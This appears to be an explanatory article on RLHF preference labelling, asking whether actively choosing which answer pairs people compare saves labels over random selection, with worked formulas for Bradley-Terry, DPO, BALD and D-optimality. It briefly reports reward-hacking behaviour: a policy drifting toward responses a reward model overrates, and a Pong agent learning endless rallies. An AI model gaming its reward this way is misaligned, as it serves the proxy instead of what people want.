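# Does choosing which comparisons humans label matter as much as collecting more labels?

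## What is chosen before a human labels a comparison?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A model that has only learned to predict text can write fluently and still give unhelpful or unsafe answers. Developers therefore train it first to imitate good example answers, then show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Each judgement still costs money, especially in fields that need experts. This cost has led to interest in active selection, in which a formula uses the current model's predictions to decide which pairs people see. The alternative is to draw pairs at random and pay people to label more of them.

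### One comparison, from prompt to training update

A comparison is a prompt with two responses, shown to a labeller who says which response is better. In their statistical survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The question was who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records only that preference, not whether accuracy, caution or length decided it.

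A reward model turns many such labels into scores. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model, replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance p that a labeller prefers response 1 to response 2 depend only on the difference between their scores, r1 and r2:

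p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

If GPT-4's answer has a score of 2 and the other answer has a score of 1, p is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

Training adjusts the reward model to lower −log p for the choice the labeller made. In the example, that loss is 0.31, but it would have been 1.31 if the labeller had picked the other answer. The push on the score gap is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising one. A comparison whose outcome the reward model predicts with near certainty will therefore usually change it very little, which is the basic reason to select comparisons carefully. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, because otherwise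 it tends to drift towards responses that the reward model overrates.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. Under the penalised objective, the best policy gives each response its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β is the strength of the penalty. Turn this round, and the reward equals β times the log of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the starting model, a for the preferred response and b for the rejected one:

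loss = −log σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b)))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same logistic curve as before. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to its starting value, by more than that of the rejected response. At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logs are zero and every comparison has a loss of about 0.69. Later, the pairs the policy still ranks wrongly produce the larger updates.

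In its original form, DPO uses a fixed dataset. Developers generate the responses once, have people label them, and train. In on-policy collection, the current policy generates the responses for each new batch of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tests an online version that updates the policy after every batch. It also tests a periodic scheme, between the fixed and online ones, that retrains the policy after every 400 batches of 64 prompts and uses it to generate the next responses. A selection rule can choose only among existing responses when the dataset is fixed, but in on-policy collection its choices also affect later responses, because the policy that generates them was trained on the earlier labels.

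Labels collected early can also become outdated. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human choices between video clips one or two seconds long. When they gathered all the labels at the beginning, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

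### Four places to choose

Developers choose the prompts first. A developer with 60,000 prompts and money for 10,000 labels has to leave out most of the prompts. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) measures how far 20 versions of a reward model disagree about the best response to each prompt. Prompts with high disagreement go to the human labeller, and the reward model labels the rest.

For each prompt, someone must then decide which two responses to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects a response to every prompt from each of 30 open-weight models, and uses one of the 435 possible pairs per prompt.

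Researchers can also choose who labels each comparison. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each labeller a reliability number, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. Doubling the reliability turns the example's gap of 1 into 2, which raises the chance of picking the higher-scoring answer from 73 to 88 percent. One number per person is crude, though, because someone can be reliable on grammar but unreliable on tax law.

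Finally, developers discard some, and sometimes most, of the labels they collect, which is part of what this field calls curation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of memory in chatbots, people compared answers written with and without access to their personal details. The researchers kept 821 of the 972 judgements after quality checks, but their reward model used only the 291 in which a person had called one answer "much better". Such curation may improve the training data, but it doesn't reduce labelling costs because the developers have already paid for the labels.

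### What a fair test holds equal

Random selection means drawing comparisons by chance from the same pool. On average, the sample has the same mix of topics and difficulty as the pool. Because random selection requires no predictions or extra computation, another selection rule is worth using only if it performs better.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether choosing which pairs humans label improves training, with mixed results. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asked humans about the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. Then they repeated the training with randomly drawn pairs and the same number of labels, 700 for the robot tasks and 5,500 for the Atari games. They called their selection rule "a crude approximation" and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. *LEMUR* (2026)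 found a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs in simulated control tasks, but how much behaviour each clip covered made more difference than which clips the researchers chose.

Comparing selection methods at an equal number of labels requires counting the grades used to choose the pairs. One common heuristic pairs the best response with the worst, but someone has to grade every response to find them. In the set-up of Melikidze and colleagues, that means 30 graded responses per prompt, compared with two for a random pair. A chart that plots results against the number of training pairs doesn't show this difference.

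The amount of training and the source of the responses also have to match. Singhal and colleagues include a control that sends the same average proportion of prompts to the labeller as their rule does, but picks them at random. Candidate generation, pair choice and the method of updating the policy stay the same. Melikidze and colleagues use the same prompts and the same 30 responses for every rule, so no rule can do better just because it had better responses to choose from. Their comparison with the original UltraFeedback dataset doesn't control for this, because it uses that dataset's own response pairs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also proposes matching the selected and unselected material on response length and initial reward scores, since the prompts that cause disagreement may simply be the ones that draw long answers, or the hard ones.

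The method of Singhal and colleagues uses fewer labels than online DPO, which sends a pair to the labeller for every prompt, but it needs more computing. Over three training runs, it used 81,800 labels and about 160 GPU-hours, while online DPO used 192,000 labels and about 67 GPU-hours. Most of the extra computing goes on writing 20 responses to each prompt and scoring them to pick two. If the resulting models were equally good, each extra GPU-hour would save nearly 1,200 labels, which is well worth it when people supply the labels but may not be when another model does.

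### How far to trust a label

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, put typical agreement between labellers at 60 to 75 percent, compared with 50 percent if both chose at random. If each labeller independently picks the better response with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 60 percent then means p is about 0.72, and 75 percent means about 0.85. A single label would therefore favour the worse response between one time in seven and a little over one in four. This calculation treats all comparisons as equally hard, which they are not, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

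Later figures mostly fall in or near that range. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of responses. Any two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80 percent agreement on 300 samples. Part of the difference between such figures comes from whether a study allows ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), where people judged 120 answer pairs, 63 percent of the disagreements were between a tie and a choice of one answer.

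People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 percent). They repeated 17 of 29 choices they had first rated "slightly better" (58.6 percent) and 34 of 46 they had rated "much better" (73.9 percent). This fits the Bradley-Terry model, in which a larger quality gap makes choices more consistent. But the groups are small, with margins of error of roughly 18 and 13 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. The result for strong preferences is arguably more sobering, since participants did not repeat about a quarter of those choices.

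Label noise is variation that remains however many labels a developer collects, whereas more labels would remove model uncertainty. Active selection is meant to choose comparisons with high model uncertainty, but a crude rule can give the same uncertainty score to a pair of equally good answers, for which the label is close to random.

### Measuring the result

Experimenters judge a selection rule by testing the models trained on the comparisons it selects. A reward-model benchmark such as RewardBench 2 checks whether the reward model gives higher scores to responses already known to be better. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to an opponent's. AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge, and corrects for length because such judges tend to favour long answers. Capability tests measure specific skills, such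 as solving mathematical word problems (GSM8K), following instructions (IFEval) and avoiding falsehoods (TruthfulQA). Safety tests check for harmful answers to dangerous requests, and often for needless refusals. Safety needs separate attention because preference training can worsen stereotyping and the handling of private information, according to evidence cited by Liu and colleagues.

These measures do not always improve together. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models built from a different model than the policy could do well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several finished responses, yet lag when used to train the policy. The 8-billion-parameter model trained by Singhal and colleagues went from 29.7 to 44.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, but only from 17.0 to 17.2 on Arena-Hard, another win-rate test with a different judge. Results also need a threshold below which differences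 are ignored. Melikidze and colleagues set it at 0.008 for their capability and win-rate tests and 0.02 for RewardBench 2, on scales from 0 to 1.

### Why the labeller is usually a model

Most selection experiments involve no people during training. A researcher comparing ten rules, each with repeated runs, would have to pay for labels in every run, and on-policy training keeps producing responses that nobody has labelled. Researchers can instead take an existing human-labelled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal only those for the comparisons the rule selects. Melo and colleagues did this with about 93,000 comparisons of summaries. This preserves the noise in real human labels but limits the rule to responses written years earlier.

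More often, a model stands in for the human labeller. Asghari and colleagues use a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scores both responses, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in scores into a probability that one is preferred, and a random draw using that probability produces the label. Singhal and colleagues skip the draw and always label the higher-scoring response as preferred. Melikidze and colleagues have a large language model grade each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and prefer the response with the higher average.

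None of these simulations fully reproduces human labelling. A simulated labeller with no noise makes close comparisons look easier to label reliably than they are, which favours any rule that selects them. Singhal and colleagues list the missing noise among their limitations. The simulator used by Asghari and colleagues does give inconsistent labels, but they vary exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The same simulator also determines the final win rate, so any difference between its preferences and people's is treated as human preference in both training and evaluation.

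Language models used as judges agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* they agreed more than 90 percent of the time. They agree with people less often. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), the combined verdicts of three models matched human judgements on 74 of 100 samples, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* a language-model judge predicted users' clear preferences only 59.6 percent of the time. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' judgements depend on how the question is worded, and recommends checking them against real human judgements where possible. It adds that people are inconsistent too, and that what matters is whether the model is worse.

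Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated labels on the same tasks. For the simulated robots, a human label was between half as useful as a simulated label and equally useful. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results of a run with 40 percent fewer simulated labels. Human labels did clearly better on one robot task, Ant, because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which guided its training better than the task's own score.

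## How does a rule decide which comparison is most informative?

In the example of the South African president, the reward model gave GPT-4's answer a 73 percent chance of winning. The label pushes the score gap by 0.27 if the labeller prefers that answer and by 0.73 if not. Weighting the square of each push by its probability and adding the results gives 0.73 × 0.27² + 0.27 × 0.73², or about 0.20. For any probability p, this sum equals p(1 − p). Statisticians call it the Fisher information of a label about the score gap. Many selection rules use it, and much of the debate about these rules is over whether it measures the right thing.

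### What one label reveals about a score gap

Fisher information is highest, at 0.25, when the two responses are evenly matched. A score gap of 2 raises p, the probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, to about 0.88 and lowers the information to 0.105. A gap of 4 raises p to about 0.98 and lowers the information to 0.018. If n people label the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). One hundred labels on an evenly matched pair give a standard error of 0.2, while the same precision at a gap of 4 takes about 1,400 labels. This is the basic case for labelling close pairs. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the example of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

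The case is weaker than these numbers suggest. One hundred labels at p = 0.98 leave a standard error of about 0.75 on a gap of 4, which is imprecise but more than enough to tell which response is better. A rule also has to rely on the current model's prediction of p, because the true value isn't known beforehand. Early in training, a pair that the model puts at 0.98 may really be close to 0.5.

### Label noise and model uncertainty

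A prediction p near 0.5 may reflect label noise, as when two responses are equally good, or model uncertainty, and p(1 − p) is the same in both cases.

An ensemble, meaning several reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points, can be used to separate label noise from model uncertainty. For example, three such models might all predict a probability of 0.5 that a labeller will prefer the first of two poems, but predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for two answers to a tax question. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so the total variance of a label is 0.25 for both. That total is the sum of label noise, which is the average of p(1 − p) across the models, where p is each model's prediction, and model uncertainty, which is the variance of their predictions. For the poems, all 0.25 is label noise because the models agree. For the tax answers, 0.143 is label noise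 and 0.107 is model uncertainty.

Suppose a labeller now prefers the first tax answer. If the three models count as equally likely hypotheses beforehand, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the one that predicted 0.9 from a third to three fifths, and cuts the weight of the one that predicted 0.1 to a fifteenth. A label on the poems leaves all three weights at a third. The expected information gain puts a number on this difference:

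expected information gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of the choice in bits, with a maximum of 1 at p = 0.5. The poems score 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the tax answers score 1 − 0.65, or about 0.35 bits. This rule is usually called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). Entropy sampling, a simpler rule, computes only H(average p). It picks the pairs whose average p is closest to 0.5, so it gives the poems and the tax answers the same score.

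Disagreement is still only a proxy for what the models have yet to learn. If all three wrongly give the longer answer a 95 percent chance of being preferred, their variance is zero and the rule doesn't select the pair for labelling.

### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

Ideally, a developer would work out how probable every possible reward function is, given the labels so far, and measure the spread. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) calls this intractable for nearly all reward models the size of a language model. Training even ten full reward models would take a lot of compute, so researchers usually share one language model among many small networks. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and each small network turns the features into a score.

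Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, put ten such networks on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Each network starts from its own random weights, and the training loss includes a penalty for moving away from them. The penalty keeps the networks near their different starting points where labels are few, so their predictions differ, but where labels are plentiful they outweigh the penalty and the predictions converge. To check the resulting uncertainty estimates, Dwaracherla and colleagues score joint predictions for several comparisons, because a single model can predict each comparison well without any sign that its errors will occur together.

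An epistemic neural network is a more general version of this idea. It takes an extra input, an index z, and gives a different score for each value of z. Asghari and colleagues build one with 100 members. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks: a "prior" network with random weights that never change, and a "differential" network that trains on the labels. The differential network learns to cancel the random output wherever it conflicts with the labels. Elsewhere the random output remains, so the members' scores differ. A separate small network provides the ordinary score. The shared language model is frozen while the differential networks train. The added networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5 percent.

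In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) use dropout instead. They repeat the prediction several times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and take the spread of the results as the uncertainty. This needs no extra networks, but the model has to be run repeatedly.

Because the small networks share one language model, they will all give two responses nearly identical scores if that model gives the responses nearly identical features. The ensemble will then show no disagreement, even if the model has learned little about how the responses differ. Asghari and colleagues list uncertainty estimates deeper in the reward model among future improvements.

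### Choosing by disagreement

The simplest rule for an ensemble is to pick the pair whose predicted choice varies most between members. Asghari and colleagues generate 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. Each of the ensemble's 100 members predicts the choice for every pair, and the labeller gets the pair with the greatest variance. One prompt asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative. The pair with the greatest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label could only show which wording the labeller preferred.

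Dwaracherla and colleagues call the same rule infomax and apply it to 100 responses per prompt. They divide by the number of predictions minus one, which would turn the 0.107 for the tax answers into 0.16, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

Which quantity the rule takes the variance of matters more. Liu and colleagues list the variance of the score gap as a common alternative to the variance of the predicted probabilities. If three members put a gap at 4, 6 and 8, the variance of the gap is 2.7. The corresponding probabilities all lie between 0.98 and 1, so their variance is below 0.0001. A developer who wants to know which response people prefer has little reason to settle whether it wins by 4 or by 8, and a rule that uses the variance of the probabilities gives this comparison low priority.

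Infomax has a weakness that Dwaracherla and colleagues point out themselves: it can spend labels on two responses that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor. They therefore also test double Thompson sampling, which works as follows:

1. Generate the candidate responses and draw one ensemble member at random.
2. Take the response to which that member gives the highest score.
3. Draw another member at random and take its highest-scoring response.
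4. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 3, up to 30 times. If they still match, pick the second response at random.

Suppose six of ten members put response A first, three put B first and one puts C first. The labeller will see A against B about 71 percent of the time, A against C 22 percent and B against C 8 percent. A response that no member puts first almost never appears. The labels therefore go to the contenders for best response. This is sensible if the aim is to find good responses, but less so if the reward model also has to recognise bad ones.

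Mehta and colleagues apply a similar idea to prompts. For each response, they estimate the chance that it would beat a randomly chosen response, with an upper and a lower confidence limit. A prompt's score is the highest upper limit among its responses minus the highest lower limit. If those limits are 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.3. They pick the prompt with the largest score and compare a random response to the one with the highest upper limit.

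### Choosing from the policy's own probabilities

In DPO, the policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response, and so a predicted choice. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, use these probabilities in two stages. They first draw a large random batch of prompts and estimate the policy's entropy on each, from N sampled responses:

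entropy ≈ −(1/N) × sum of log π(response) over the N responses

High entropy means that the policy spreads its probability over many responses. They keep the prompts with the highest entropy, generate two responses, a and b, to each, and compute the implicit reward margin:

margin = |β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b))|

The pairs with the largest margins go to the labeller. The model then trains again from its starting weights on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats until the label budget runs out.

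Entropy here measures uncertainty about which response the policy will write, not about which response people prefer. A request for a poem has thousands of good answers, so the policy can have high entropy on it even if its implied reward is accurate. Entropy also tends to be higher for prompts that draw long answers, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.

The preference for large margins conflicts with Fisher information. Muldrew and colleagues argue that the most useful label is one that corrects a confident mistake. Under the DPO loss, a label that contradicts a 95 percent prediction has a weight of 0.95 in the update, while a label that confirms it has a weight of 0.05. An evenly matched pair has a weight of 0.5 whatever the label. Based on this weight alone, confident predictions produce larger updates on average only if more than half of them are wrong.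 That could happen early in training, and the responses in such pairs may also differ more, which makes the rest of the gradient larger. But the advantage should shrink as the model improves. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) note in *ActiveDPO* that later in training, the model often already ranks large-margin pairs correctly.

Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, start from the same gradient and reach the opposite rule. The Sharpe ratio comes from finance, where it divides an investment's expected return by its volatility. In their version the return is the size of the training update. Before the label arrives, that size can take two values, one proportional to 1 − p if the labeller prefers the first response, and one proportional to p if the labeller prefers the second. If both outcomes are equally likely,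 the average is proportional to 1/2 and the standard deviation to |2p − 1|/2. The rest of the gradient cancels, which leaves

score = 1/|2p − 1|

The score is 1.25 at p = 0.9 and 5 at p = 0.6, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0.5. The gradient cancels, so it doesn't need to be computed, which saves two backward passes per pair. A second version weights the two outcomes by the model's own prediction, which gives 2√(p(1 − p))/|2p − 1|. Both formulas fall steadily as p moves away from 0.5, so they rank the pairs in a given pool in the same order as entropy sampling does. Despite the financial reasoning behind it, the rule just selects the pairs that the policy predicts to be closest, and it can't separate the poems from the tax answers.

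The margin and the Sharpe ratio also cannot rank pairs before the first update, because π still equals π₀ and all pairs tie. At that stage, only the entropy filter of Muldrew and colleagues can distinguish one prompt from another.

### Covering what earlier labels missed

The rules described so far score each pair separately. But a label on one pair also gives the reward model information about pairs with similar features, so the value of a label depends on which other pairs the developer has labelled.

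The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues give the number of features as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, an older open model from Meta. If Δφ is the difference between the features of the two responses, the Fisher information from a set of labels is a matrix:

I = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) × Δφ Δφᵀ

The inverse of this matrix approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights. Shen and colleagues choose the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of I. This criterion, called D-optimality, comes from the classical theory of experimental design. Maximizing the determinant shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie.

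Suppose there are only two features, politeness and accuracy, and a budget of two labels. Two of the candidate pairs differ by 1 in politeness and have p = 0.5. A third differs by 1 in accuracy and has p = 0.88. Labelling both politeness pairs gives a matrix with 0.5 and 0 on its diagonal, so the determinant is 0 because the labels give no information about how much people value accuracy. Labelling one politeness pair and the accuracy pair gives a determinant of 0.25 × 0.105, or about 0.026. D-optimality therefore selects the accuracy pair even though its outcome is easier to predict.

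Shen and colleagues also propose a version that adds the information from all earlier labels before computing the determinant, so that each new batch covers what earlier batches missed. Leaving p(1 − p) out of the formula gives a rule based only on coverage. Coreset methods, also in their comparison, search for a small set of pairs from which a model would learn nearly the same thing as from the whole pool.

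The mathematics is exact only for a model with fixed features. In practice the features change as the language model trains, so the mathematics is an approximation. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good it is for deep reward models.

Lin and colleagues extend the idea from the last layer to the whole policy. For each response they compute the gradient of the implicit reward, meaning the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to raise it. Let g be the difference between the gradients of the two responses. Their rule, ActiveDPO, picks the pair with the largest value of

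√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where V is the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs already selected. V is what provides the diversity. If earlier choices have brought its politeness entry to 9 and its accuracy entry to 1, a new politeness pair scores 1/3 and a new accuracy pair scores 1. Since the size of a gradient depends partly on the length of the response, Lin and colleagues first rescale every gradient to length 1. The formula has no p(1 − p) in it, so a close pair gets no advantage from being close.

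### The same pairs under different rules

The example also includes two pairs besides the poems and the tax answers. In the first, a correct answer is compared with gibberish, and all three models give the correct answer a 98 percent chance of being preferred. In the second, a detailed email is compared with a brief one, and the models give the detailed email a 60, 90 and 99 percent chance.

| Pair | Entropy of the average prediction | Variance of the predictions | Expected information gain (bits) | Average predicted score gap |
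|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poems | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two tax answers | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Correct answer and gibberish | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Detailed and brief email | 0.66 | 0.028 | 0.15 | 2.4 |

Entropy sampling and the Sharpe ratio rank the poems and the tax answers equally. Variance and information gain rank the tax answers first and the emails second. A rule that favors large gaps, such as the second stage of Muldrew and colleagues' method, selects the gibberish first. "Active selection" therefore covers rules that would choose almost opposite data for the same label budget, so a good or bad result for one rule is weak evidence about the others.

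Rules based on variance or information gain rarely pick a pair with a very large gap, even though they don't select directly for small ones. When the gap is very large, the ensemble members usually all put the probability close to 1, or all close to 0, so they can't disagree strongly about it.

### What the theory guarantees

Theorists usually study a simpler problem in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They prove bounds on label complexity, which is the number of labels an algorithm needs to reach its goal, and on regret, which is the total reward it loses by not giving the best response every time.

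Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, analyse an algorithm that collects a label only when its uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order d²/Δ and the number of labels at most of order d²/Δ², where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest amount by which any inferior response falls short of the best one. Neither bound grows with the number of prompts, whereas an algorithm that always collects a label needs one more for every prompt. However, the right threshold depends on Δ, which is unknown in practice. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, d² is already about 17 million, far more than any label budget in this field, so the bound is useful for showing how the number of labels scales but not for predicting it.

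Mehta and colleagues bound the loss on the worst prompt rather than the average across prompts. For a linear reward, the bound falls roughly as d/√T after T labels, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. They assume the reward is smooth in a specific mathematical sense and that they know a limit on its complexity. Like those of Ji and colleagues, their bound is an upper limit for one algorithm, so it doesn't prove that random selection would need more labels.

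Worst-case bounds also ignore whether a particular pool of comparisons is easy or hard. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give what they describe as the first guarantee for this problem that depends on the actual pool. Their goal is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in it. For that purpose, they argue, the width of a confidence interval is the wrong thing to minimise. If the estimated gap for one pair is 3 ± 2, its sign is already clear. If another pair has a gap of 0.2 ± 0.5, the interval is much narrower but includes zero. Their simple greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

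confidence width − |predicted gap|

Subtracting the estimate from the half-width of its interval gives −1 for the pair at 3 ± 2 and 0.3 for the pair at 0.2 ± 0.5. D-optimality would tend to favour the first pair, because its interval is wider.

The guarantee itself covers a more elaborate algorithm, which repeatedly divides its labels among the pairs and drops those whose sign it has settled. The main term in its label complexity is

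ρ* = smallest possible value, over all ways of dividing the labels, of the largest (variance ÷ gap²) of any pair

where the variance is that of the estimated gap, per label spent. The hardest pair therefore sets the total. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm with the same reliability. Apart from logarithms and a fixed constant, the two differ by a factor of at most 1/(8p(1 − p)), with p taken at the largest gap in the pool. That factor is about 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2, and about 7 if gaps reach 4.

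This result requires that the features are known and fixed, that no pair is an exact tie, and that developers can collect independent labels on the same pair as often as they like. The algorithm has a warm-up phase whose length grows roughly as d² and depends on how lopsided the most lopsided pair is. At the end, it collects new labels for the entire selected set, because the confidence formula holds only for data chosen without looking at the labels.

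Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule has an advantage in one constructed case. There are d pairs, each testing a different feature, and all have a gap of 1 except the last, which has a small gap ε. A rule that always reduces the widest interval needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Random selection would do about as badly as the widest-interval rule, since only one label in a hundred would go to the pair with the small gap.

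The value of that saving depends on the goal. At a gap of 0.1, labellers prefer the better response 52.5 percent of the time. Hardly anyone would notice if a reward model got this pair wrong, yet the criterion counts the error as heavily as any other. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the quality of the language model trained on it.

Lin and colleagues support ActiveDPO's selection rule with a proof that the quantity it maximises sets an upper limit on the error in the estimated reward difference. The rule therefore picks the pairs where that error could be largest. The proof applies to very wide, fully connected networks trained with an extra penalty. They argue that the conclusion also holds for the architecture of language models. They give no bound on the number of labels needed.

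### Batches and the cost of scoring

The theoretical algorithms often pick one pair, wait for the label and update the model. Nobody trains a language model this way, because updating after every label would be far too slow. Dwaracherla and colleagues, for example, collect 32 labels between updates.

When pairs are chosen in batches, a rule that scores every candidate separately and takes the top 50 may pick 50 versions of the same comparison, because it doesn't update the scores between choices. Comparing whole batches would avoid this, but there are about 10¹⁰⁹ ways to choose 50 pairs from 3,000, so researchers use shortcuts. Lin and colleagues choose the pairs one at a time and update V after each choice, which lowers the scores of similar candidates before any labels arrive. BatchBALD, an extension of BALD, estimates the information in a batch jointly. Asghari and colleagues take only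 one pair per prompt, which limits repetition as long as the prompts vary.

Shen and colleagues start with every candidate pair in the pool and calculate how quickly the determinant would fall if that pair were given less weight. They keep the pairs with the largest effect. This method is fast, but it compares each pair with the whole pool rather than with the rest of the batch, so it can select two near copies of an unusual pair.

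The amount of computation needed for scoring depends mainly on what a rule requires from the language model. Entropy, margins, the Sharpe ratio and last-layer designs require only forward passes, the same operation as computing the probability of a text. ActiveDPO also requires a backward pass for each response, to obtain the gradient. Lin and colleagues shrink the gradients with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model, but each gradient is still 1 to 2 percent of the model's size. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient would have at least 70 million numbers, and V would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ entries. They therefore compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which approximately preserves the similarities between gradients. V then has 67 million entries and fits easily on one graphics card.

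Ensembles of small networks take little compute by comparison. The language model processes each response once, the small networks turn the resulting features into scores, and comparing the 120 pairs that Asghari and colleagues consider for each prompt takes only arithmetic. As in the method of Singhal and colleagues, generating the candidate responses takes more compute than choosing between them. Asghari and colleagues generate 16 per prompt instead of two.

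## Does active selection beat random selection for the same number of labels?

Active selection sometimes beats random selection, but much less reliably than the formulas imply. Reported savings range from zero to about 90% of labels, and the largest come from experiments in which a model replaced the human labellers.

### Early tests on human judgements

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that none of three active selection rules gave a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. They compared the models after 4,096 labels, with five training runs per rule, using real human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For each label, their algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000 and revealed the human choice only for the one the rule ranked highest. One rule picked the comparison with a predicted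 outcome closest to 50 percent, another picked the one on which an ensemble's predictions varied most, and the third was a form of Thompson sampling. Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier attempt to actively choose which comparisons people label when fine-tuning a language model.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it as the labeller. They then knew the true probability of every choice, so they could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were furthest off. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, and even the higher figure explains only about 13 percent of the variance. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number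 of labels needed, but if they are right, it also makes the ensemble's disagreement a poorer guide to which labels to collect.

They think the rule based on predictions near 50 percent failed because label noise varies widely between pairs of summaries and is often large enough to obscure the model's uncertainty.

A modest saving in labels could also easily have gone unnoticed, because the experiment left little room for one selection method to outperform another. Even with all 93,000 labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human choices only 62 percent of the time, give or take 3 points, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

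In 2024, Melo and colleagues tested selection methods on the same human labels, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and up to 24,000 labels. Choosing comparisons by expected information gain, a rule called BALD, was again no better than random selection on the Reddit summaries. They noticed that only about 70 percent of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct. Their own method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. To predict human choices as well as random selection did, BAL-PM needed 33 percent fewer labels on the Reddit posts and 68 percent fewer on news articles, which were not in the training data. BALD alone also beat random selection on the news articles at some label counts.

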